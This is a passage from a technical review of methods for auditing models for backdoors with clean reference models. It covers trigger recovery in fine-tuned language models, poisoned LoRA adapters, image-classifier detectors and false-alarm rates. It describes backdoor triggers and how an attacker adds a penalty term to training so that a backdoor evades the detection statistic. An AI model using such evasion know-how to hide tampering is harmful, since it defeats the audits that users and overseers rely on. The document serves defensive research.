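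| Token | Raw score | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

The word "capital" has the highest raw score, but almost any fine-tune of this base model would give it a score near 9. The score for "ledger" is lower, but it is ten standard deviations above what is normal for that word.

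The auditor takes each token's highest standardised score across the ten places scanned, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and reports the top token. For the real "Quartz ledger" model, that token was "ledger". The auditor can then confirm the backdoor by running the model on likely phrases containing that word.

How much the clean baseline helps depends on the base model. Khilar writes that the method recovers nothing without standardisation, and in one comparison the standardised score found the trigger in all three models while the raw score found it in none. But in earlier development tests, a raw score found a trigger token in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models. It failed on all three GPT-2 models and all three Pythia models, and standardising fixed the failures in both families.

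The clean fine-tunes apparently don't need to share the suspect model's task. In a test with six trigger phrases, the method found all six whether the clean models had been trained on the same task or an unrelated one. This is encouraging for an auditor without the supplier's data, but the test measured only whether the method could identify the triggers in backdoored models, not how often it would raise false alarms on clean ones.

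### Fourteen triggers out of fourteen

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing, created four new trigger phrases and trained two SmolLM2 models on each. The top token belonged to the trigger in all eight models. The same was true of six GPT-2-medium models trained on two other phrases, although Khilar had already used those phrases in experiments that influenced which layers to scan. That makes 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors across two model families. The result also held for all six backdoored models in a third family, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left them out of the count because the family's clean models answered only 57% of questions correctly.

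The decoys are a weaker control than they seem, because a method that found the most frequent unusual word would also pass the test. The word "ledger" appears in the trigger and in two of the five decoys, while "tally" appears in only one decoy. If each phrase is equally common in the training data, as Khilar intended, the trigger's words occur three times as often as words found only in a decoy.

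A control from the development stage suggests that phrase frequency explains part of the result. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar ranked tokens by their raw scores against the base model. The token "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in an "honest twin", a matching model without the backdoor, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean fine-tune. A repeated phrase therefore seems to leave a clear trace even without a backdoor, and the backdoor strengthens that trace. An honest supplier's model might also stand out from the clean references if its training data repeat an unusual phrase, such as a product name.

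### Clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate

The auditor flags a suspect model as backdoored if the highest standardised score of any token exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the highest such score among clean models that the auditor used neither as the reference nor for standardising. Khilar reports that this rule flagged every backdoored model. Working backdoors scored between 2.2 and 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2 and between 1.96 and 6.95 times on GPT-2.

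The clean models first used to measure false alarms all had the same training recipe. Khilar then tested clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate. Two scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the detector wrongly flagged two of the six clean models in that run. An auditor would rarely know the learning rate used to train such models.

A small example suggests why this happens. Suppose the auditor's recipe moves a weight by about 10 units, plus or minus one, in every clean fine-tune. The auditor then learns to treat a difference of one or two units between clean models as normal. A clean model trained at a quarter of the learning rate might move the weight by only 2.5 units, so it differs from the reference by 7.5. Khilar gives a similar explanation for layers that a supplier did not train, and the method leaves those layers out.

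The correction is to give all the changes the same overall size before subtracting:

*D*′ = *D* · *m* / ‖*D*‖,

where ‖*D*‖ is the size of a model's change at one of the scanned places and *m* is the median size among the clean fine-tunes. If all the weights moved a quarter as far as usual, the 2.5 in the example becomes 10 and the difference disappears. As with the normalised weights in TrojAI, the direction of the change stays the same, so a backdoor that affects some tokens more than others remains visible.

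With this correction for a known harmless difference, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in the run of 50 suspects. The score of one backdoored model trained at twice the usual learning rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold. Raising the threshold by 7% would also have cleared the two clean models, but an auditor would have known to do that only after testing them.

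Zero false alarms among six clean models is compatible with a false positive rate (FPR) of up to 39% at the 95% confidence level. The threshold is also based on few models. For Qwen it is based on just one, so even an exchangeable clean suspect would exceed it half the time. Rescaling corrects only the size of the change. A different optimiser, dataset or number of epochs could also alter its direction, and Khilar did not test whether such differences cause false alarms.

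The experiments also cover only one synthetic task and one kind of hidden behaviour. An attacker who knows the statistic can train a backdoored model so that the method no longer identifies the trigger. The main results use models with at most about 500 million weights. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, an early version of the method that used raw scores ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the standardised version at that size.

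### Detecting poisoned adapters

Research on adapters covers larger models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds the product *BA* of two thin matrices to selected weight matrices. The thin matrices' shared inner dimension, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. People share these adapters online as small files. An adapter is itself the change from the base model, so an auditor can examine it without subtracting the base weights. The detectors below classify an adapter as clean or poisoned but do not identify the trigger.

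With enough labelled examples, such a detector can work on models of up to 13 billion weights. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to distinguish clean adapters from poisoned ones by their weights. They trained a separate network for each of seven base models, and the AUC was 1.000 on all of them, including Llama-2-13B. By comparison, MNTD had an AUC of only 0.510 on adapters that make Llama-2-7B follow instructions. In one test of the new detector, 100 labelled adapters were enough for 97% accuracy.

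Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, achieved the perfect separation on three model families mentioned earlier with simpler features. They describe the change to each of four attention matrices in one layer with five numbers, including its size and how far a single direction dominates it. The models had two to three billion weights. Each model needed its own detector and threshold, based on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the most informative number differed between families.

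The accuracy of these detectors also depends on how the supplier made the adapter. When Sun, Cong and colleagues applied a detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters to AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, the AUC was 0.000, meaning every poisoned adapter scored below every clean one. A detector trained on rare-word triggers also did poorly on unfamiliar attacks, with 50% accuracy on each of three other kinds of trigger.

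In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) found a similar reversal when looking for harmful training objectives instead of triggers, using 38 adapters for a model with three billion weights. A classifier perfectly separated healthy adapters from ones trained on reversed preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. But it scored every adapter built by inserting a direction directly into the weights lower than the healthy ones, giving an AUC of 0.00. Those adapters could not produce coherent text, so this is an extreme mismatch. The perfect separation is also hard to interpret, because all the healthy adapters came from ordinary supervised training instead of DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method as well as the harmful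 objective.

### Four clean adapters and a larger model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) set a threshold from clean adapters alone, which is closer to an audit with clean shadow models. The adapters turn a language model into a filter that recognises malicious prompts, and the backdoor makes it accept any prompt that begins with a particular citation of a technical standard. Lelle measured the size of the change each adapter made to 196 matrices and used the standard deviation of those sizes as the detection statistic. The threshold was the highest value among four clean adapters. On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, all 30 poisoned adapters exceeded it, giving an AUC of 1.00.

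On the version with seven billion weights, the AUC fell to 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. Poisoning had shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation on the larger one. The random seed had a bigger effect than the poison. All adapters with one seed, clean or poisoned, scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵), while those with another scored between 6.23 and 6.42.

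The comparison between model sizes is not quite fair, because six of the 19 poisoned adapters for the larger model were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and most of them had weak backdoors. But weak backdoors cannot explain the whole drop, because three adapters with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96% and the same average on the statistic as the clean adapters.

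Model size may not be the only cause either, because the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56 on a Llama model with just one billion weights. Four other statistics perfectly separated the three clean Llama adapters from the three poisoned ones, but with so few adapters, any single statistic would do that by chance one time in ten.

Khilar cites the drop from 1.00 to 0.65 as the only measurement of a weights-only detector across model sizes, but overlooks the results of Sun, Cong and colleagues on the 13-billion-weight model. The two findings are compatible because Sun, Cong and colleagues trained their detector on the full weights of many labelled adapters, while the detector that dropped to 0.65 reduced each adapter to one number and had four clean references. Poisoning can still leave a usable trace in a larger model, even where a simple clean baseline misses it.

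Thresholds transferred less well than accuracy, even on a single base model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, Lelle applied the threshold of 1.052 from rank-16 adapters to adapters of other ranks. The values in the table are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Verdict with the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | None flagged |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | Only poisoned ones flagged |
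| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | All flagged |

The statistic separates clean from poisoned adapters at every rank, but its values for both shift as the rank changes. As with Khilar's learning rates, this happens because the statistic measures the size of a change, which depends on the training settings. Rank is easier to account for than learning rate because the adapter's configuration file usually states it, so the auditor can train clean references with the same rank.

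Lelle also built a detector that runs the model. It adds various phrases to malicious prompts and measures how far the most effective phrase stands out from the average. Lelle set the threshold at 0.025, again the highest value among four clean adapters for the smaller Qwen, and it correctly classified six poisoned adapters and one clean one for the seven-billion-weight model. The test was favourable because several of the phrases resembled the trigger. In a later experiment on the smaller model, with a slightly different list of phrases, a clean adapter scored 0.031. This exceeds the threshold, though Lelle does not discuss it as a false alarm. Such a result is unsurprising because the threshold was based on only four clean adapters.

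## What makes shadow models a fair baseline

Each of the six audits asks for something different from the auditor and has its own characteristic failure.

| Audit | Access to the suspect | Auditor's data | What the auditor must know of the recipe | Reference models | Detection statistic | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, Xu and colleagues | Queries that return probabilities | 2% of the training set, or similar data | Little, if the pool mixes architectures | 2,048 clean, 2,048 simulated backdoored | Meta-classifier's score on ten tuned probes | Missed most backdoors on road signs and house numbers in a re-test |
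| CBD, Xiang and colleagues | Queries that return labels | 5,000 images for most tasks | Architecture; the tests also matched the settings | 10 to 100 clean | Local dominant probability (LDP) | Triggers that do not survive noise |
| BProm, *Prompting the Unseen* | Queries that return probabilities | 1–10% of the test set, plus an unrelated dataset | Nothing in principle | About 20, clean and simulated backdoored | Random forest's vote on prompted outputs | All-to-all backdoors |
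| TrojAI linear classifier, Huster and colleagues | Weights | None, but labelled models | Architecture, and a similar production process | 120 to 288 labelled models in most rounds | Weighted sum of 1,000 selected weights | Chance-level results with mismatched reference models |
| Mystery shopping, Berta and colleagues | Outputs, plus weights for some probes | The full training set | All of it | 14 clean, 14 simulated backdoored | Median distance from the clean models | Fine-grained tasks such as recognising faces |
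| Clean fine-tunes, Khilar | Weights | Enough to fine-tune clean models, on any task | Base model | Five clean, plus a reference and held-out clean models | Highest standardised token score | Attackers who train against the statistic |

Xiang and colleagues point out that an auditor who already had accurate clean classifiers for the task could use those instead of auditing someone else's. This objection doesn't apply to mystery shopping, because the authority wants to check the provider and has no use for the model. Most other auditors must use shadow models that differ from the suspect in ways unrelated to backdoors, and the effect of each difference depends on how it moves the threshold.

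### Two kinds of error

Suppose clean suspects score 10 on average and backdoored suspects score 14, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The auditor flags any suspect that scores more than two standard deviations above the pool's average.

| Clean pool | Threshold | Clean suspects flagged | Backdoored suspects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the clean suspects (average 10, deviation 1) | 12 | 2% | 98% |
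| Scores too low (average 8, deviation 1) | 10 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| Scores too high (average 13, deviation 1) | 15 | Almost none | 16% |
| Varies too much (average 10, deviation 3) | 16 | Almost none | 2% |

Which row applies depends partly on the statistic. If the statistic measures distance from the pool, as in mystery shopping, almost any mismatch moves clean suspects further away and causes false alarms. CBD's LDP can move either way, because a mismatch may make the shadow models either more or less sensitive to noise than clean suspects are. When a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models is applied to an unfamiliar kind of model, the direction of its error is unpredictable.

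### Amount and source of data

CBD misses backdoors when it has too little data, because poorly trained shadow models raise the threshold. The average result of the test with 100 images per class understates this effect because road signs come in 43 classes, so the auditor still had 4,300 of 5,000 images. On house numbers and CIFAR-10, where only 1,000 images remained, average detection fell from 87% to 72%.

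An audit based on distance would probably err the other way and flag a well-trained clean suspect, because that suspect would differ from a pool of weak models. MNTD's clean-only version used such a pool and often failed, but its AUCs do not separate false alarms from missed backdoors, so the prediction of false alarms is an inference.

The evidence on data from another source is more reassuring but incomplete. MNTD performed almost as well with substitute data when the pool included simulated backdoors, and Khilar could identify triggers using clean models fine-tuned on an unrelated task. Neither test measured how often clean suspect models would cross a threshold set with such a pool. Training the pool on the supplier's own poisoned data should lead to missed backdoors, but none of the six cases tested this.

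### Architecture and training recipe

In the clearest tests on unfamiliar architectures, the detector became worse at ranking backdoored models above clean ones. MNTD's AUC on new architectures fell to chance when all its shadow models shared one simple architecture, but stayed above 80% when they covered five. BProm still worked after the one change of architecture it was tested on. AUC does not show whether the errors are false alarms or missed backdoors. Using only clean shadow models with the wrong architecture would probably cause false alarms, but CBD and mystery shopping always used the suspect model's own architecture, so they did not test this.

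The direct evidence suggests that an unfamiliar training recipe causes false alarms. An unfamiliar learning rate made Khilar's detector flag two of six clean models. That result is compatible with a true false positive rate (FPR) anywhere from 4% to 78%, so the experiment is better evidence that false alarms increase than of how much they increase.

The same mismatch caused the opposite error in an earlier version of the method. An attacker can avoid changing the layers that an auditor is likely to scan, so Khilar tried ignoring places where the suspect's weights had moved much less than in the clean fine-tunes. In the two backdoored models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the weights had moved so little everywhere that this rule left nothing to scan, and the method recovered neither trigger. An unknown learning rate can therefore cause either error, depending on how the auditor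 uses the measurement.

The evidence for other settings is weaker. Many TrojAI detectors are sensitive to the number of epochs, but this does not show which kind of error to expect. Berta and colleagues predict that shortened training will cause false alarms, but that prediction is untested.

### Clean models that differ only in their seed

An auditor can reproduce variation between seeds without knowing anything about the supplier. A pool of shadow models that left out this variation would be too narrow and cause false alarms. But even a fair pool will miss backdoors if changing the seed alters a clean model more than a backdoor does. This happened to Lelle's statistic on a language model with seven billion weights, where the seed had a larger effect than the poison.

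Scores can vary widely between clean models, even for small classifiers. Among the 20 clean house-number classifiers that Xiang and colleagues trained on balanced data, LDP averaged 0.445 with a standard deviation of 0.125, so a clean model two standard deviations above the average would score about 0.70. Some of this spread may come from the measurement, because the auditor computes each LDP from one randomly chosen image per class.

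Khilar's 2026 measurements suggest that the spread also depends heavily on the base model. Khilar compared how far fine-tuning moved the weights of clean models that shared a training recipe. The table gives the smallest and largest movement at any scanned place, divided by the median movement at that place.

| Base model | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.85 | 1.20 |
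| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 | 1.27 |

A movement 10% below the median would be unusual for SmolLM2 but ordinary for the other two. An auditor who measured the normal range on SmolLM2 and applied it to Qwen would raise many false alarms. These ranges come from small groups of models, so the true ranges are probably wider.

Extreme values are even less stable. At the same place in the network, the highest token score from one clean model was between 2.3 and 3.0 times the highest from another. An auditor who sets a threshold from a single clean model can easily be wrong by a similar factor.

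### Pool size

The simplest rule flags a suspect that scores above every clean model in the pool. If a clean suspect is exchangeable with the *N* clean models, the average false positive rate of this rule is 1/(*N* + 1). That is 20% for four models, 7% for 14 and 1% for 99. Adding a model can raise the highest clean score but never lower it, so a larger pool gives fewer false alarms but more missed backdoors. Khilar notes that a related rule also becomes weaker as the defender collects more clean models.

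With a standard conformal *p*-value and a fixed 5% level, a small pool has the opposite effect, because a test with fewer than 19 shadow models can never produce an alarm. Both results follow from arithmetic and do not depend on the experiments.

The experiments are harder to interpret. CBD's average detection rate was almost the same with 10 shadow models as with 100, but the rate changed more within individual groups. For patches on house numbers, it rose from 75% with 10 shadow models to 95% with 100, while for patches on CIFAR-10 it fell from 85% to 75%. Each group had 20 suspects, so these are differences of four models and two.

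Training more shadow models also cannot correct a mismatch between their training setup and the deployed classifier's. If an auditor uses the wrong learning rate, the threshold will be wrong even if a thousand models make the estimate precise.

### Probe inputs

Uninformative probes lead to missed backdoors. In nearly every comparison of probe inputs in the image studies, random noise was the worst choice or close to it. Khilar's method does not query the suspect model, but it still requires choosing the context in which the base model is given each token. The method found a trigger token in 7 of 12 backdoored models when each token stood alone, and in 10 of 12 when each token followed one of five neutral openings.

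Probes can also cause false alarms if the auditor prepares them differently for the suspect and the pool, as BProm does with its two kinds of prompt search. Berta and colleagues use adversarial and inverted images, which depend on the model under test. They avoid the problem by treating each pool model in turn as the suspect when they set the threshold, and generating images for it in the same way.

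An attacker who can predict the measurement can train against it. In three of the six cases, researchers tested this by giving the backdoored model an extra penalty. The training objective has the general form

*L* = *L*(task) + λ · *S*(model),

where the first term rewards learning the task and the backdoor, *S* grows as the model looks more suspicious to the auditor, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about hiding. Xu and colleagues used the meta-classifier's score as *S*. Berta and colleagues first trained a clean model, then penalised the backdoored one for giving different logits on the customer's images. Khilar penalised the response of the changed weights to the trigger's tokens.

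Khilar's attacker hid both of the backdoors tested so that the method could not recover them at any of four penalty strengths. Both still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. In all eight of these models, however, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, and lost its lead only when the method combined the results. Reporting the top token from each place would have caught the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would produce.

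### Whether to add simulated backdoors

A detector trained only on clean shadow models tends to err by raising false alarms, because harmless differences look suspicious. Adding shadow models with simulated backdoors reduces that risk, but the detector may then learn to find only similar backdoors and miss others.

MNTD did much better than its clean-only version, which is strong evidence that simulated backdoors can help. The evidence for the second risk is mixed. MNTD handled unfamiliar attacks well in its original tests but did badly in the re-test, while BProm needed only one kind of simulated attack. *Prompting the Unseen* attributes this to BProm's focus on an effect that different backdoors share, and reports that simulating more kinds of attack helped only marginally. CBD's success with clean models alone also depends on such an effect.

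### What an alarm is worth

Even with a perfectly matched pool, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are. The version of CBD that set its threshold with known labels had a true positive rate (TPR) of 89.4% at an FPR of 5%. Suppose an auditor applies it to 10,000 models, of which 1% have backdoors. It would flag about 89 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 89 of the 584 flagged models, or about 15%, would have a backdoor.

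If *r* is the share of all models that have backdoors, the share among flagged models is

*r* · TPR / (*r* · TPR + (1 − *r*) · FPR).

| Models with backdoors | Share of flagged models that have one | Share of passed models that have one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |

In most of the published tests, about half of the models had backdoors, as in the last row. None of the six cases includes an estimate of the share among models that people download or buy, so the 1% is an assumption. Whatever the starting share, an alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of a backdoor by TPR/FPR, or about 18. If the starting share is 1%, an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor to about 15%, which is a good reason to investigate a supplier but not to accuse one.

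If 1% of models have backdoors, the FPR would have to be 0.9% or lower at the same TPR for half of the alarms to be genuine. Even with no false alarms, an auditor would need to test about 330 clean models to establish with 95% confidence that the FPR is that low. The main tests of CBD, BProm, mystery shopping and Khilar's detector used six to 50 clean suspects per task.

These figures count all alarms equally, but a score far above the threshold is stronger evidence of a backdoor than one just above it. Khilar's two false alarms were barely above the threshold, while working backdoors on SmolLM2 and GPT-2 scored about twice the threshold or more. The gap was narrower on Qwen, where some backdoors scored only 1.34 times the threshold, and a more severe mismatch could raise a clean model's score further.

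### From an unusual model to a tampered one

A high score is evidence that the suspect differs from these clean models. By itself, it doesn't show that someone tampered with the training, which an accusation requires, or that a trigger works, which a buyer may care about more. An honest supplier can produce an unusual model by using an unusual learning rate, and a natural Trojan gives an attacker a working trigger that nobody planted.

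Tampering can also leave a trace without a working backdoor. Khilar destroyed the backdoor in one Qwen model by retraining part of the model on clean data, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. Khilar also reset all the scanned weights of a backdoored model to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The statistic therefore detects something that accompanies the backdoor rather than the weights that make it work.

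After an alarm, an auditor can try to recover a trigger. Popovic and colleagues do this using only queries, starting from a random trigger, making a small random change and measuring whether more images move to the target class. They keep changes that help and occasionally accept one that hurts so the search doesn't get stuck. A small improvement may not change any image's predicted label, so they use a smoothed attack success rate that still captures it.

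If the search finds a pattern that reliably changes the model's answers on new images, the model is unsafe to use, whatever the cause. Popovic and colleagues note that such a weakness may be deliberate or accidental. Running the same search on the clean shadow models would help the auditor tell which, since a planted trigger should work better than any pattern it finds in those models. A failed search proves less, because the auditor must specify the kind of trigger in advance, such as a patch, a filter or a warp.

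Retraining with a matched recipe tests whether a harmless difference in training caused the alarm. The auditor asks the supplier for the learning rate, number of epochs and other settings, then trains a few clean models with them. If the suspect now falls within the pool's range, the recipe probably explains the alarm. If the supplier will not share the settings, the auditor can vary them across the pool, but a more varied pool will also hide more backdoors. If the harmless difference is known, the auditor may save work by removing its effect from the statistic, as Khilar did by rescaling. Records of the training run could show where the supplier departed from the agreed procedure.

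A buyer who needs the model anyway can try to repair it or screen its inputs. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) retrained backdoored models on correctly labeled images that contained the recovered trigger. The attack success rate fell below 10%, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its original level. Input screening works better after a backdoor has been confirmed. *Prompting the Unseen* tested two detectors of triggered images, which had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.79 on a model with a patch backdoor but about 0.5 on a clean model, where they would reject harmless images for no benefit.

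### Looking for an odd class within the suspect

The main alternative to a reference pool is to compare the suspect's classes with one another. Neural Cleanse, the best-known detector of this kind, searches for the smallest trigger that sends clean images to each class. For class *c*, it looks for a mask *m* and a pattern *p* that minimise

average loss[*f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*), *c*] + λ · ‖*m*‖₁.

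The first term is small when the trigger makes the model *f* assign images *x* to class *c*, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. If nine classes need masks of 60 to 80 pixels and a tenth needs only nine pixels, the tenth is probably a backdoor's target.

Methods that don't use shadow models save the work of training them and avoid any mismatch between them and the suspect classifier. Some of these methods also need no data from the suspect's task. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) generates artificial internal features for each class and examines how the last layers process them. The method of Jindal and colleagues needs 1,000 unlabelled photographs of unrelated subjects and 32 optimisation steps per class.

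Neural Cleanse is limited by its reliance on small masks. Jindal and colleagues audited versions of CLIP adapted by prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's image and text networks unchanged and trains a small extra network to adjust the class descriptions for each picture. A backdoor in that extra network can respond to a faint change across the whole picture. On these models, Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. Jindal and colleagues' own method, which searches for faint changes to the whole picture, had an AUC of 0.973 and classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

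Their decision rule has a problem that shadow models do not have. It gives each class a *z*-score, its distance from the average class in standard deviations, and flags the model if the highest is at least 2. But with *K* classes, the highest possible *z*-score is √(*K* − 1), reached when one class stands out and the others are identical. For a four-class model this is only 1.73, so the rule could never flag it. With many classes, one may reach 2 by chance. If the scores of 50 classes followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about two thirds of clean models.

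Jindal and colleagues' results suggest that real scores behave better than that. However, their 50 models appear to comprise one clean and four backdoored versions for each of ten datasets. That would mean only ten clean models, so if all three errors were false alarms, the false positive rate would be 30%. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with labelled clean and backdoored models where these are available, which again requires a small reference pool.

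Comparing classes is harder when there are several targets, because they raise the mean and standard deviation used to judge each class. If *t* of the *K* classes stand out equally, each has a *z*-score of √((*K* − *t*)/*t*). For ten classes, that is 3.0 with one target, 2.0 with two and 1.5 with three. A rule based on medians tolerates more targets, but if every class is a target, there are no normal classes to compare them with.

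Berta and colleagues tested detection with a backdoor in all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their own method, which uses clean models for comparison, detected this easily, but SODA, which looks for an outlying class, did not. On robust models, SODA's Youden's J fell from 0.64 with one target class to 0.21 with ten. On ordinary models it did badly with either one or ten, so multiple targets explain only part of its failure.

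Recent tests on unfamiliar models also leave room for improvement. In *No Trust Issues Here*, Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which detectors had one minute and a small set of clean images to judge each hidden model. They began with MM-BD, which looks for a class that the model can be made to predict with unusual confidence. It reached about 60% accuracy. They raised this to 78% by starting the search from the features of real images and changing the statistical test for an outlying class, among other adjustments. The winning team reached 79%.

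*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) replaces the search for a trigger with a small amount of extra training. The method trains a low-rank adapter towards each class in turn. A backdoor should already have prepared the model to assign images to its target class, so the adapter for that class should need only a small change, in a direction similar to the existing weights. The method runs once with clean images and once with images generated from the model. Across 89 backdoored models, the two runs agreed on a class 70% of the time, and that class was the target in 98% of those cases. When they disagreed, a shortlist of about two classes contained the target 63% of the time. Because every model had a backdoor, these figures measure how well the method finds the target class, but not its false positive rate.

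Comparing classes within a model also assumes something much like exchangeability, that a clean model's classes look alike. They often don't, and a clean model may have one class that is unusually easy to reach. This may help explain Neural Cleanse's frequent false alarms in Xiang and colleagues' tests. Clean shadow models can show whether the same class is unusual in clean models generally, so an auditor who can train a few would benefit from running the within-model test on them too.

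Neither approach can find every backdoor. Cryptographic results reviewed by Khilar show that, under certain hardness assumptions, no efficient method can detect some deliberately constructed backdoors, even with full access to the weights.
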